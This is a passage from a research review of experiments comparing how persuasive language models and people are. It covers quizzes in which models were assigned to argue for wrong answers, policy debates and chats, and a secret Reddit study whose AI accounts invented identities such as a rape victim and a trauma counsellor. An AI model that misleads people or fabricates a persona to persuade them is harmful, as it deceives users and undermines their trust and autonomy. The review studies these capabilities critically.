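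These numbers are much less reliable than they look. The statistical model estimates six quantities from only 12 results, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may be fitting chance patterns in the data. After adjusting for format and subject, the model also implies that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more persuasive than GPT-4, which seems unlikely.

The models tested also varied with the format. The GPT-3 models wrote only single messages, and Anthropic's Claude models took part only in interactive exchanges. Only GPT-4 was tested in both formats. Its interactive results all come from the debates by Salvi and colleagues, and its single-message results all come from one study of health stories. The estimated benefit of conversation therefore rests largely on a comparison between these two studies, which differed in much more than format.

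When Hölbling and colleagues added the studies in chronological order, the average moved from a slight human advantage towards zero. Better models could explain this, but later studies also used more conversation, and one gave the model personal data.

The meta-analysis's search ended on 22 May 2025, so it could not include the debates with Llama 3.1, the 192 debates on government intervention or the later contests with champion debaters. Its seven studies also do not include Havin and Kleinman's free discussions on Telegram. Only two of its 12 estimates come from debates in which both sides had assigned positions, and both are for the 2023 version of GPT-4.

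## Quizzes and decision games with assigned targets

Some researchers ask questions that have a correct answer instead of asking for opinions. They can then randomly assign persuaders to argue for the correct answer or a wrong one, and pay listeners for answering correctly, which they couldn't do with opinions on a sugar tax. Such questions also help show how well people argue against what they believe. Persuaders who have seen the correct answer know when they are defending a wrong one, so researchers don't have to guess what they believe.

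### A quiz with bonuses for both sides

Liu and colleagues ran their main experiment in February 2025 with 1,242 people in the United States, of whom 354 were persuaders and 888 took the quiz. Of the quiz takers, 354 had a human persuader, 354 had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 180 worked alone. Everyone received £5 for about half an hour. The 50 most persuasive humans, the 50 most accurate quiz takers with a persuader and the 25 most accurate who worked alone each got a further £10. About one in seven human persuaders earned this bonus, so those who expected to finish in the middle had little reason to try harder.

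The quiz had ten questions with two options each. Some tested general knowledge, such as whether venison is ox meat. Others paired a real answer with an invented one, such as whether the Incas or the "Shiamesh" were the civilisation that had no writing. The rest asked for forecasts, such as whether petrol in California would be cheaper in two weeks. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Persuaders saw the correct answer, except for forecasts, where they saw only the recent trend. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and that its advice might not help them.

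In a follow-up, 374 people took the quiz with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese language model, and 185 took it alone. Questions on finance and conspiracy theories replaced the forecasts. The follow-up had no human persuaders, so Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek with those in the main experiment, using only the two kinds of question that both had discussed. The table shows compliance, the percentage of questions on which quiz takers chose the answer the persuader was assigned to promote.

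| Questions | Persuader | Arguing for right answers | Arguing for wrong answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in the main experiment | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6 | 45.7 | 67.5 |
| All in the main experiment | Humans | 85.1 | 35.4 | 59.9 |
| General knowledge and invented answers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0 | 40.0 | 67.2 |
| General knowledge and invented answers | DeepSeek v3 | 91.9 | 34.7 | 62.6 |
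| General knowledge and invented answers | Humans | 89.8 | 28.2 | 59.3 |

Claude's overall lead over humans was 7.6 points, with a confidence interval from 4.7 to 10.6. The lead was 10.3 points when it argued for wrong answers and 3.5 points when it argued for right ones. Without the 12 questions that over 90 per cent of solo quiz takers had answered correctly, the lead for right answers fell to 2.7 points and could have been due to chance. DeepSeek's lead was statistically significant only for wrong answers, and the comparison is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people to DeepSeek or a human.

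People who took the quiz alone got 70.2 per cent of the answers right. Those with a human persuader got 78.0 per cent right when the persuader argued for the correct answer and 62.4 per cent when the persuader knowingly argued for a wrong one. Both figures are 7.8 points from the solo result, so humans seem to have misled people as effectively as they informed them.

But accuracy had more room to fall than to rise, because only about 30 in 100 answers were wrong without a persuader. Truthful humans corrected a net 7.8 of these, or 26 per cent, while deceptive humans turned 7.8 of the roughly 70 right answers wrong, or 11 per cent. Claude corrected 41 per cent of the wrong answers when truthful and turned 22 per cent of the right ones wrong when deceptive. By this measure, both humans and Claude were more effective when truthful.

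This advantage may come from what quiz takers already know, so it doesn't show that people lie badly. Someone who knows that vampire bats live on blood will probably reject "insects" however well a persuader argues for it, while someone with a wrong answer may only have guessed. Claude also did roughly half as well with falsehoods as with truths, which suggests that much of the gap comes from this prior knowledge rather than from human discomfort with lying.

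### How the models' lead faded

Compliance with Claude started about 13 points higher than compliance with human persuaders and fell by about one point with each question, leaving a lead of roughly 4 points by the tenth. DeepSeek started about 7 points ahead and had lost its lead by the end. Human persuaders did as well on the last questions as on the first.

The models became less persuasive mainly when they argued for wrong answers. Liu and colleagues looked at quiz takers who had stayed at least 80 per cent confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Compliance with Claude was 60.5 per cent after such an experience and 72.6 per cent otherwise. With human persuaders, the same experience made almost no difference (59.1 against 60.0 per cent). That group also included well-informed quiz takers, so knowledge alone can't easily explain the lower compliance with Claude.

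There is only weak evidence that people forgive a human's mistakes more readily than a machine's. About half the quiz takers with a human persuader thought they were talking to an AI, and they complied about as much as the others. The models' style may have mattered more. Claude often expressed complete certainty, which may have made it more persuasive at first but less credible once a quiz taker caught it in an error.

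### A game about revealing the right facts

Someone persuading a quiz taker can succeed without learning anything about them. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* describes a game in which this is much harder. Theory of mind is the ability to understand people's actions in terms of what they know and want. Planning with it means working out how to change their minds, for instance by asking what they value before choosing what to tell them.

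The persuader has to get the persuadee to choose a particular one of three policy proposals, say A. The proposals have different effects on three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader sees all nine effects, while the persuadee knows only five and at first prefers C. A persuadee who knew all nine would prefer B. To win, the persuader has to reveal two particular facts and withhold others. If the persuadee wants safe models and fast development, the persuader might say that A speeds up development and C makes models less safe, but not mention the merits of B.

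In some games the persuader could see what the persuadee knew and wanted, and in others the persuader had to find out by asking. The researchers ran both versions with three kinds of persuadee and compared humans with OpenAI's o3 as persuaders. The table shows the percentage of games in which the persuadee chose the persuader's proposal.

| Persuadee | o3, preferences visible | Humans, preferences visible | o3, preferences hidden | Humans, preferences hidden |
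|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer program | 65 | 22 | 6 | 29 |
| People with assigned preferences | 66 | 35 | 51 | 34 |
| People with their own values | 94 | 54 | 43 | 37 |

The program always chose the proposal that best matched its preferences, answered questions truthfully and never volunteered information. When the program's preferences were hidden, o3 did no better than a persuader who revealed facts at random, while humans succeeded in 29 per cent of games.

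For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 152 people and gave the human persuadees preferences to follow. Persuaders earned a dollar for each success, and persuadees earned a dollar whenever they made the choice that best fit their assigned preferences. Across both versions of the game, o3 succeeded 58 per cent of the time and humans 35 per cent. In the third experiment, with 79 people, persuadees followed their own values, which the researchers had estimated from a survey. Success rates rose to 66 per cent for o3 and 45 per cent for humans.

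Both kinds of persuader therefore did 8 to 10 points better when persuadees kept their own values, and o3's lead hardly changed, from 23 points with assigned preferences to 21 with real ones. The two experiments had different participants, so the improvement may have other causes. The size of the lead is also uncertain. The researchers discarded more than half the games, mostly because the persuadee's first choice did not fit the assigned or stated preferences. Only 41 games with o3 remained in the third experiment, and the 94 per cent in the table comes from 18 of them. Even if the games are treated as independent, the 21-point lead has a margin of error of about 17 points. In the games with hidden preferences, o3's leads over humans could have been due to chance.

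Humans planned better than o3 when they faced the program, but o3 persuaded people more often. A likely explanation is that persuading people required less planning. Against the program with hidden preferences, o3 revealed an average of 5.3 facts per game, about twice as many as the humans, and asked fewer questions. That approach fails when one fact too many makes B the best choice. The results don't show that individuals who plan well persuade badly, because nobody tested the same person at both tasks.

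People were easier to persuade than the program. They could mention what they wanted without being asked, so o3 succeeded in half the hidden games of the second experiment even though it asked only 0.4 questions per game. When two proposals looked equally good, the program kept its first choice, but a person could switch to the one the persuader wanted. People with their own values could also come to care about something new.

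The researchers tested this explanation by calculating what the program would have chosen after each conversation in the third experiment. It would have picked the persuader's proposal in 12 per cent of o3's games and 4 per cent of the human persuaders', far below the actual success rates. Most of the persuasion therefore came from something other than carefully selecting facts, though the estimate of what each persuadee valued may have been wrong in some games. In the second experiment, where the researchers had set the preferences, persuadees never chose worse than the program would have, so o3 was not simply talking them into bad decisions.

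In the third experiment, persuadees could follow their own values, but persuaders still had to promote whichever proposal the researchers assigned. The game is useful evidence on whether o3 can persuade people who have real preferences, but it can't show how well human persuaders would have done with a proposal they supported.

### Arguing for true and false answers

In their fourth experiment, Jones, Wong and colleagues (*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, 2026) recorded human persuaders' own answers before assigning them a position. The experiment therefore comes close to the crossed design, which compares people arguing for and against what they believe.

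All participants first answered two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. Each persuadee then discussed five questions with an "advisor", either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-5. Persuadees learned the correct answer after each conversation but earned nothing extra for being right. The researchers assigned the advisors' positions regardless of what the human advisors believed, and human advisors argued against their own first answer 48 per cent of the time.

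Persuadees chose the advisor's assigned answer in 83 per cent of conversations with GPT-5 and 65 per cent of conversations with humans, including conversations in which they already agreed with the advisor. On the fifth question, where the advisor always disagreed with the persuadee and was right half the time, the success rates were about 71 per cent for GPT-5 and 48 per cent for humans. Nearly half the people in the GPT-5 group were there because no human partner was free, but GPT-5 still led when they were excluded.

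The next table shows the percentage of persuadees who switched to the advisor's answer on that fifth question.

| Advisor | Arguing for the true answer | Arguing for the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78 | 63 |
| All humans | 65 | 33 |
| Humans who had first given the answer they argued for | 56 | 43 |
| Humans who had first given the other answer | 74 | 26 |

Human advisors had a 32-point advantage when the answer they argued for was true. GPT-5's advantage was 15 points and narrowly missed statistical significance. The true answer was also GPT-5's default position, so either the truth or the default could explain its advantage. The difference between the human and GPT-5 advantages could be due to chance, so the results don't establish that humans depend more on the truth than GPT-5 does.

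Overall, humans succeeded almost as often when they argued against their own first answer (48 per cent) as when they argued for it (50 per cent). But with only 123 such conversations, the margin of error on the difference is about 18 points either way, so a substantial benefit from believing the assigned answer could easily have gone undetected.

The two lower rows suggest that the average may combine opposite effects. People defending a falsehood did worse if they had originally chosen the correct answer (26 against 43 per cent). Jones and colleagues suggest that people may find it hard, mentally or socially, to make a good case for something they believe is false. But people who argued for a true answer they had originally rejected also believed it was false, at least at first, and they did best, at 74 per cent. If arguing insincerely generally made people less persuasive, both groups would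 have done worse.

The questions may explain part of this pattern. If both people initially gave the correct answer, the question was probably one of the easier ones, and the persuadee would have been hard to mislead. This doesn't explain the 74 per cent, but each of these four figures comes from only about 30 conversations. In what appears to be a wider set of conversations, Jones and colleagues also report that humans arguing for the truth succeeded 57 per cent of the time if they had first got the question wrong and 55 per cent if they had got it right. The advantage of having rejected the true answer may therefore be mostly chance.

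Sincere persuaders may also have lacked good reasons for what they believed. When defending a true answer, humans made false statements in 35 per cent of conversations, compared with about 5 per cent for GPT-5. One person claimed that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". A persuader who says this may sincerely believe the correct answer but still fail to convince someone who knows a little physics.

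### When the truth has an advantage

The three earlier experiments by Jones and colleagues, which used students as persuadees and had no human persuaders, help explain why truths were easier to argue for than falsehoods. When students were unsure of their answers, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 persuaded them of falsehoods about as often as of truths. Across all four experiments, the researchers estimated that a model arguing for the truth had an advantage of only about 1 percentage point with persuadees who were 50 per cent confident, but 17 points with those who were 90 per cent confident. Confidence made people much harder to persuade when they were right than when they were wrong.

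The advantage of true answers over false ones also required a conversation. In one experiment, some students saw only a line telling them which answer the AI recommended. When they disagreed with this advice and received no feedback, 25 per cent switched if the recommended answer was true and 32 per cent if it was false. In full conversations under the same conditions, the figures were 81 and 48 per cent. Talking seems to let people test an argument against what they know. This fits the quiz results, because many of the quiz questions were easy enough for people to catch a false claim.

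Catching a false claim does not always make people wary of the persuader. Students who received no feedback followed GPT-4.5's last recommendation 89 per cent of the time after four wrong recommendations and 90 per cent after four right ones, but the quiz takers complied less with Claude after catching it in a false claim. The students were unsure of their own answers to the last question, so they may have followed an adviser they already doubted because they had nothing better to rely on.

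### When a persuader gives up

A persuader assigned a false answer may admit that it is wrong, which Jones and colleagues call concession. Language models conceded in 8 per cent of conversations when arguing for a falsehood, but in only one of 1,467 when arguing for the truth. With persuadees who had disagreed with them, they succeeded in 8 per cent of conversations when they conceded and 71 per cent when they did not.

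Some falsehoods were much harder to defend than others. One question was about when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. The correct answer is day 9. Models that had to argue for day 5 conceded 54 per cent of the time, and this question accounted for almost half of all their concessions.

Concessions can make true arguments look more persuasive than they are. Suppose that true and false arguments both succeed 70 per cent of the time as long as the persuader keeps making them. If persuaders concede in 10 of every 100 conversations about falsehoods, and succeed in 8 per cent of those, the success rate for falsehoods becomes

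0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 8 = 63.8 per cent.

The truth now seems to have an advantage of about 6 points, although the false arguments worked just as well whenever a persuader made them.

Discarding these conversations instead leads to underestimating the advantage of arguing for a true answer. Persuaders concede most often when their position is hopeless or the other person understands the question. Removing those cases leaves the falsehoods that are easier to defend and the people who are easier to persuade, while nearly all the conversations about true answers remain.

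The researchers checked how much this mattered for the models in 677 conversations that began in disagreement and in which the advisor's past accuracy did not reveal whether the current advice was true. Arguing for the truth multiplied the odds of success by about 1.7. After they removed the 12 conversations with concessions, the figure was about 1.5 and narrowly missed statistical significance. They treat the lower figure as a minimum for persuaders who can't concede. The higher figure is more relevant to what happens when a company instructs a chatbot to mislead people, because the chatbot may concede.

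GPT-5 never conceded in its 702 conversations, so explicit concessions can't explain why it did better with true answers. Humans conceded in 6.4 per cent of theirs, often in their first message. In a broader check, humans never argued for the assigned answer in 9.1 per cent of conversations. When the persuadee disagreed, these persuaders succeeded 3 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the rest.

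If everyone had argued as instructed, human persuaders would therefore have succeeded about 5 percentage points more often on the fifth question, which is roughly a fifth of GPT-5's lead. This assumes that people ignored the instruction as often there as elsewhere. Some who ignored it may have been unwilling to argue for an answer they thought wrong, and others may have misunderstood the task or not bothered. If they mostly had false answers to defend, as the models that failed to argue did, they also account for part of the 32-point gap between humans' success with true answers and with false ones.

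### Beliefs without an answer key

The quiz and the advice experiment give little sign that people are much less persuasive overall when they argue against what they believe. But those beliefs were answers to puzzles and trivia, such as whether the Earth would be rougher than a billiard ball, which most people can give up without regret. People may mind much more when the belief matters to them, as it might to a nurse who has to argue against higher nursing pay.

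On moral and political questions, researchers can't separate the advantage of being sincere from the advantage of being right, because these questions have no agreed right answers. The 32-point advantage of the truth therefore has no clear equivalent in a debate about school holidays, and the 2-point difference between sincere and insincere advisors can't be used to predict how well a committed campaigner would do.

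Persuaders would also refuse to argue for different reasons in a policy debate than in a quiz. A persuader who abandons an assigned quiz answer about sourdough has probably noticed that it is wrong, whereas someone who won't defend a policy she finds cruel may still understand the case for it. Jones and colleagues say it is unclear how far their results apply to politics and ethics, and add that both people and models might persuade better if they could choose their own positions.

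## Unscripted conversations in which people speak for themselves

Few experiments compare a model with people who argue for their own opinions. The closest is by Havin and Kleinman, whose participants discussed public policy in Hebrew on the messaging app Telegram. An experiment on Reddit went further by letting people choose their topics, but it had no randomised human group, and the researchers ran it without users' consent.

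### The Telegram chats

Havin and Kleinman asked 46 people 20 yes-or-no questions and kept the five that divided opinion most and drew the most confident answers. Four were about whether the state should raise child allowances, tax foods high in saturated fat, require urban renewal of a building when some flat owners object, or give grants to companies that encourage working from home. The fifth was about whether Israel's court has an imbalanced amount of power relative to the executive.

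In the main experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 200 participants to four groups of 50. One group chatted with other participants and another with a GPT-4 bot. The other two groups only read a paragraph on each question, written either by one of 50 people recruited earlier or by the bot. Everyone knew whether their partner or author was human. Participants answered the five questions before and after chatting or reading, and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 10.

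Participants only had to cover all five topics and stop when they felt they had finished. Nobody told them to persuade each other. The bot had more guidance, including instructions to be assertive, use examples and acknowledge counterarguments. Its name, occupation, opinions and confidence were drawn at random for each participant. A second model, GPT-4o, then shortened each of the bot's messages and rephrased it to match the participant's way of writing.

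The table shows the percentage of answers that changed.

| Format | Bot | Human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live chat | 19.2 | 23.6 | −4.4 points |
| Written paragraphs | 18.4 | 21.2 | −2.8 points |

Havin and Kleinman conclude that people adopted the views of models and humans to a similar extent, and that talking to a partner had no more effect than reading a paragraph.

### Whether the bot matched the humans

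The experiment was too small to show that the bot and the humans were equally persuasive. Each group gave 250 answers, so if every answer were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in live chat would be

−4.4 ± 1.96 × 100 × √(0.192 × 0.808/250 + 0.236 × 0.764/250),

or about −12 to +3 points. The bot may have changed little more than half as many answers as the humans did, or slightly more than they did.

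The true interval is probably wider, because each participant gave five answers and two people in the same chat influenced each other. If answers from the same participant had a correlation of 0.1, the interval would run from about −13 to +4. If each participant had changed either all five answers or none, it would run from about −20 to +12.

With live chats and written paragraphs combined, humans led the bot by 3.6 points. Before allowing for clustering, the interval runs from a human lead of about 9 points to a bot lead of about 1. But in two small preliminary experiments the bot did better. The 28 people who chatted with it changed 23.6 per cent of their answers, while the 40 who chatted with each other changed 21 per cent. The humans' lead in the main experiment may therefore be due to chance.

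Havin and Kleinman also report Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. They label these BF10, which normally means evidence for a difference over no difference, but interpret them as support for no difference. Comparing the bot with humans gives 3.42 in live chat and 7.69 in writing. Comparing live chat with writing gives 9.39 for humans and 13.41 for the bot.

The label is almost certainly wrong. The largest value goes with the smallest difference, the 0.8 points between the bot's two formats, and the smallest value goes with the 4.4-point difference in live chat. If the values measured evidence for a difference, the pattern would be reversed. The researchers therefore seem to have interpreted the numbers correctly, but 3.42 is modest evidence. It would leave someone who began by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely 77 per cent sure that there was no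 difference.

The lack of an untreated group also makes it hard to tell how much persuasion occurred. The researchers treat a share of changed answers clearly above zero as evidence of influence, but the share can't be negative, so answers that changed for other reasons would also raise it.

If 15 per cent of answers would have changed anyway, the bot would have changed an extra 4.2 per cent in live chat and the humans an extra 8.6 per cent, about twice as many. The difference would still be 4.4 points and no more certain, but the two would no longer look nearly equal.

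Some evidence suggests that the live chats influenced people. Participants changed their answers more often when they had disagreed with their partner at the start, and tended to keep them when they had agreed. This pattern was weaker among those who read the bot's paragraphs, who did not reliably keep their answers even when they had agreed at the start. Some of the changes in that group were probably due to wavering rather than influence.

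Confidence rose in every group, though the small increase among people who read the bot's paragraphs could have been due to chance. It rose by about the same amount whether or not people changed their answers, so a conversation can leave someone surer of an opinion they already held.

### Sincere humans and a bot with random opinions

The humans gave their own opinions and the bot's were random, so sincerity could explain the humans' small lead. The random opinions may also have hurt the bot's performance, since some would have contradicted the opinions it gives by default.

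Other features of the experiment may have helped the bot. It had instructions to be assertive, while the humans had no goal except to cover the topics. The humans also could not choose subjects they knew well, which removed an advantage people often have when they argue for their own views.

Both kinds of pair probably disagreed at the start on about half the questions, because the bot's opinions were random and the researchers had picked questions that divided people.

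The result makes it unlikely that this early GPT-4 bot was much more persuasive than humans, but it is consistent with humans being substantially more persuasive than the bot. It also provides little evidence about newer models.

### The secret experiment on Reddit

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Every direct reply has to challenge some part of the opinion. If a reply makes the poster reconsider, even partly, the poster can award it a "delta". Commenters choose which posts to answer and what to argue.

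Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies there from November 2024 to March 2025, and described the results in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They replied to 1,061 posts, leaving out any that required knowledge of events after 2023. They randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply:

- For a generic reply, the model saw only the post.
- For a personalised reply, it also saw the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments.
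- For a community-style reply, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o that they had trained on comments that had earned deltas.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B wrote the generic and personalised replies. For each post, the system produced 16 drafts, and a language model picked one through a knockout tournament. The researchers say one of them checked every comment for harmful content.

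| Source of reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, community style | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human commenters | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The random assignment supports comparisons among the three kinds of AI reply. Personalisation made little difference, and training on successful comments seems to have made the replies worse. Human commenters were not part of the random assignment, so the gap between humans and AI could have other causes.

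The human figure covers all direct replies, including careless ones. The AI figures cover only the draft selected from 16, which the system usually posted soon after the original post. The researchers report that the results held when they adjusted for how quickly a comment followed the post, but they couldn't adjust for effort in the same way.

They also compared the AI with individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year. Personalised replies ranked in the 99th percentile of these users, and in the 98th percentile of experts, the users who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year. This comparison is harder to dismiss, because experienced commenters could pick the posts they had the most to say about, while the AI had to answer nearly every post.

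The analysis also left out posts that were later deleted, which reduced the number of posts from 1,061 to 478. If the three kinds of reply were equally common, about 70 of the remaining replies earned deltas. Even if every reply to a deleted post had failed, the AI's success rate would have been 6.6 per cent, more than twice the human figure. So the deletions can't explain the whole gap, though they could make it look much larger.

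The Decoder gives broader totals of 1,783 AI comments and 137 deltas, or 7.7 deltas per 100 comments. This rate is not comparable with those in the table, because there were more comments than posts and follow-up comments in a discussion count separately.

Another problem is that the AI accounts made up experiences. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), they posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, among others. They could claim whatever experience suited the argument, while people who speak honestly for themselves can draw only on their own lives. The accounts' success may therefore partly reflect how persuasive a false biography is.

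### Objections to research without consent

Neither the forum's users nor its moderators agreed to the experiment, and the forum's rules prohibited AI-generated comments. The researchers acknowledged breaking those rules but argued that the topic was important enough to justify this, that disclosure would have made the study impossible, and that people on the forum were asking for counterarguments anyway.

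Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, wrote on Bluesky that the study was among the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University was concerned about the forum itself, which depends on users trusting that they are talking to people. Users who ask for counterarguments have not thereby agreed to hear them from a machine with an invented personal history.

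Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* criticised the researchers for going beyond the values-based arguments that the ethics board had initially approved. Retraction Watch later learned that the researchers had not followed recommendations from the university's ethics committee. The committee planned a stricter review process, and the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning.

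At first, the university told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university later said the results would not be published. Reddit's top lawyer was considering legal action at the time. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers apologised, withdrew their plan to publish and said they had permanently stopped using the data. The figures therefore come from a preliminary summary that other researchers can't check against the data.

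The moderators said they were happy to help researchers who approached them first. They contrasted the experiment with research by OpenAI, which had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts without experimenting on users. Using downloaded posts avoids deceiving anyone, but it can't show whether the original poster would have changed their mind. Researchers could instead ask users to agree in advance to receive some unlabelled AI replies over several months. Those who agreed might differ from other users, but they would not know which replies came from a model.

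### When the model moves too

In an unscripted conversation, the persuader can also change position. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) measured this with 266 US participants and GPT-4o. Each participant gave an opinion on one of 50 everyday controversies, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Two groups then chatted for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which argued the opposite view. One group used a standard version, and the other used a version that knew their background and earlier opinions. A control group instead read a fixed opposing statement and could search the web.

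The researchers put all opinions on a five-point scale. After the conversation, they asked the model for its rating, based on what had been said. The standard version's rating had moved by an average of 1.19 points and the personalised version's by 1.48, equivalent to 30 and 37 points on a 0–100 scale. The difference could be due to chance.

People's opinions changed by an average of 0.87 and 0.93 steps in the two chat groups, against 0.75 in the control group. Jiang and colleagues conclude that people barely shifted while the model moved substantially towards them. But they counted the size of each person's change regardless of direction. If opinions moved in both directions in the control group but mostly towards the model in the chat groups, the averages could look similar even though the chats had persuaded people.

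The published averages suggest that this happened. In the standard group, the average gap between person and model shrank from 3.46 steps to 1.71, a reduction of 1.75. The model moved by only 1.19 steps on average, so even if it always moved towards the person, people must have closed the rest:

1.75 − 1.19 = 0.56 steps, or 14 points on a 0–100 scale.

With the personalised version, the same calculation gives at least 0.42 steps, or about 10 points. The gap in the control group seems to have hardly changed, since adjusting for it made almost no difference to the estimates. If the averages cover the same conversations, people moved towards the model by more than the headline result implies. However, the researchers report analysing 259 participants, but the three groups they list total 249.

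It is also unclear whether people persuaded the model. GPT-4o started from an assigned position far from the participant's, often near one end of the scale, so it had more room to move towards the participant than away. It may also have returned towards a more moderate default position, whatever the participant argued. To separate these explanations, researchers could start the model from its default position and see whether participants who disagree with it in opposite directions move it equally far.

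The participants' most common methods of persuasion had similar success. The model changed its stance after 41 per cent of their logical appeals, 40 per cent of their emotional appeals and 40 per cent of their personal stories. Another language model identified these changes of stance, and it could misclassify a polite acknowledgement as a concession. In one example, GPT-4o thanked a participant for describing how compulsory community service had led her to enjoy volunteering, and the other model counted this as movement towards her view.

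Changes of stance became rarer as conversations went on, for both people and models. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, about half the participants barely changed their views, while the others changed theirs considerably early on and then drifted partly back. A persuader may therefore gain little by continuing after the first few exchanges.

A chatbot may also affect the conversations people have with each other afterwards. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 participants prepare for a discussion with another person by talking to a chatbot that opposed their views, reinforced them or stayed balanced. Participants whose chatbot opposed them changed their opinions more but trusted the chatbot less. Those whose chatbot reinforced their views used more agreeable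 language with the other person. Comparing a chatbot with a human partner in separate conversations would miss this effect on later discussions.

### What changes when people know it is an AI

Havin and Kleinman acknowledge that telling participants about the bot may have made it less persuasive. Researchers can test this by keeping the persuader the same and changing only what they tell people about it.

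Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, studied 955 people who held a conspiracy belief or another belief that most experts would reject. Each had a two-round chat with GPT-4o, which used facts and evidence to argue against the belief. The researchers told each person, at random, that they were talking to an AI or an "expert", and varied whether the model wrote in a more human style.

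Confidence in conspiracy beliefs fell by 10 points on a 0–100 scale, and confidence in the other beliefs fell by 5. The label and writing style made no significant difference. Every participant started with at least 50 per cent confidence, so some of the drop may have been high ratings returning towards the average. That should not affect the comparison between labels, because the researchers assigned them at random.

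Judging from the precision of the other estimates, the AI and expert labels could differ by up to about 4 points, so the result does not rule out an effect of labels. The researchers also report a Bayes factor of more than 518,000 in favour of no effect, but this covers six effects together, including the label, the style and their interactions. If the evidence were spread evenly across the six, each would have a Bayes factor of about 9.

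Not everyone believed the expert label. Of the participants told they were talking to an expert, 45 per cent later described their partner in a way that clearly implied a human, and 21 per cent suspected an AI. The rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who had detected the AI didn't change the result. Participants who were told their partner was an expert were more likely to drop out, at 47.5 per cent against 42.7 per cent, but the result held when the researchers assumed that nobody who dropped out had changed their mind.

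These findings suggest that disclosure alone probably did not make the Telegram bot much less persuasive. But correcting a factual belief is a different task from debating a tax, and people may not respond to an expert as they would to a fellow participant. The experiment also had no human persuader, so it compares labels rather than people and models.

Telling people that a model is politically biased has a clearer effect. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 people in the United States who disagreed with most economists on an issue such as whether tax cuts pay for themselves. They all knew they would be talking to ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4.1 and tried to persuade them of the economists' view over three rounds.

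Before the chat, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. A stronger version of this warning also described the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and included a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Another group read only that AI systems can be biased, and a control group read nothing.

| Information before the chat | Fall in agreement with the mistaken claim (0–100 scale) | Reduction in persuasion |
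|---|---|---|
| None | 30 points | n/a |
| Bias towards the opposing party | 23 points | 23% |
| The same, with details about Altman | 21.5 points | 28% |

Among people who had strongly agreed with the mistaken claim, 34.4 per cent of the control group gave it up completely, compared with 22.1 per cent of those given the stronger warning. Both party warnings also reduced persuasion compared with the general warning about bias, so suggesting that ChatGPT was on the other side had an effect beyond any effect of saying that AI can be biased.

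The percentage reductions may be underestimates. No group had a conversation on an unrelated topic, so some of the 30-point fall might have occurred without any persuasion. If 5 of those points had come from people answering again, the stronger warning would have reduced persuasion from 25 to 16.5 points, or by 34 per cent.

The transcripts suggest that people who received the stronger warning resisted by arguing more. They wrote longer messages and showed little sign of losing interest or simply dismissing the evidence. A language model made these judgements by comparing pairs of transcripts. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no reliable difference between Democrats and Republicans in how much the warning reduced persuasion.

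People who speak for themselves can face the same distrust if their opinions reveal which party they support. The experiment didn't include warnings about a human partner's politics, so it can't show whether suspicion of bias reduces a model's persuasiveness more than a person's.

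## Language models against expert human persuaders

Most people who have competed against language models in persuasion experiments were amateurs. Experts are harder to beat, and two earlier comparisons with them found no clear winner. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, an experiment with 4,955 people, GPT-4's messages on divisive US political issues were about as persuasive as those of human experts, and more persuasive on some issues. Telling GPT-4 to imitate the language and beliefs of a political party made no significant difference overall. Belluzzo and colleagues also found that Llama 3.1 performed about as well as experienced debaters. But the GPT-4 experiment involved no conversation, and the Llama debates were scored by who won.

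Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how much expert persuaders and language models changed people's opinions in live text conversations. The June version of their study was titled *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*. The latest version, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, adds a follow-up from September 2026.

The four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 persuadees, who did not know whether their partner was a human or a model. The first three measured attitudes to ten UK policy stances. Each stance mentioned a drawback, such as keeping the monarchy even if it costs taxpayers. A typical persuasive conversation lasted seven turns and 14 minutes. Persuadees could take part up to five times in these experiments, on a different issue each time.

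### How the researchers chose and prepared the humans

The random laypeople were Prolific workers who roughly matched the UK population. They received no notice or practice, so their results show how well ordinary volunteers persuade without help.

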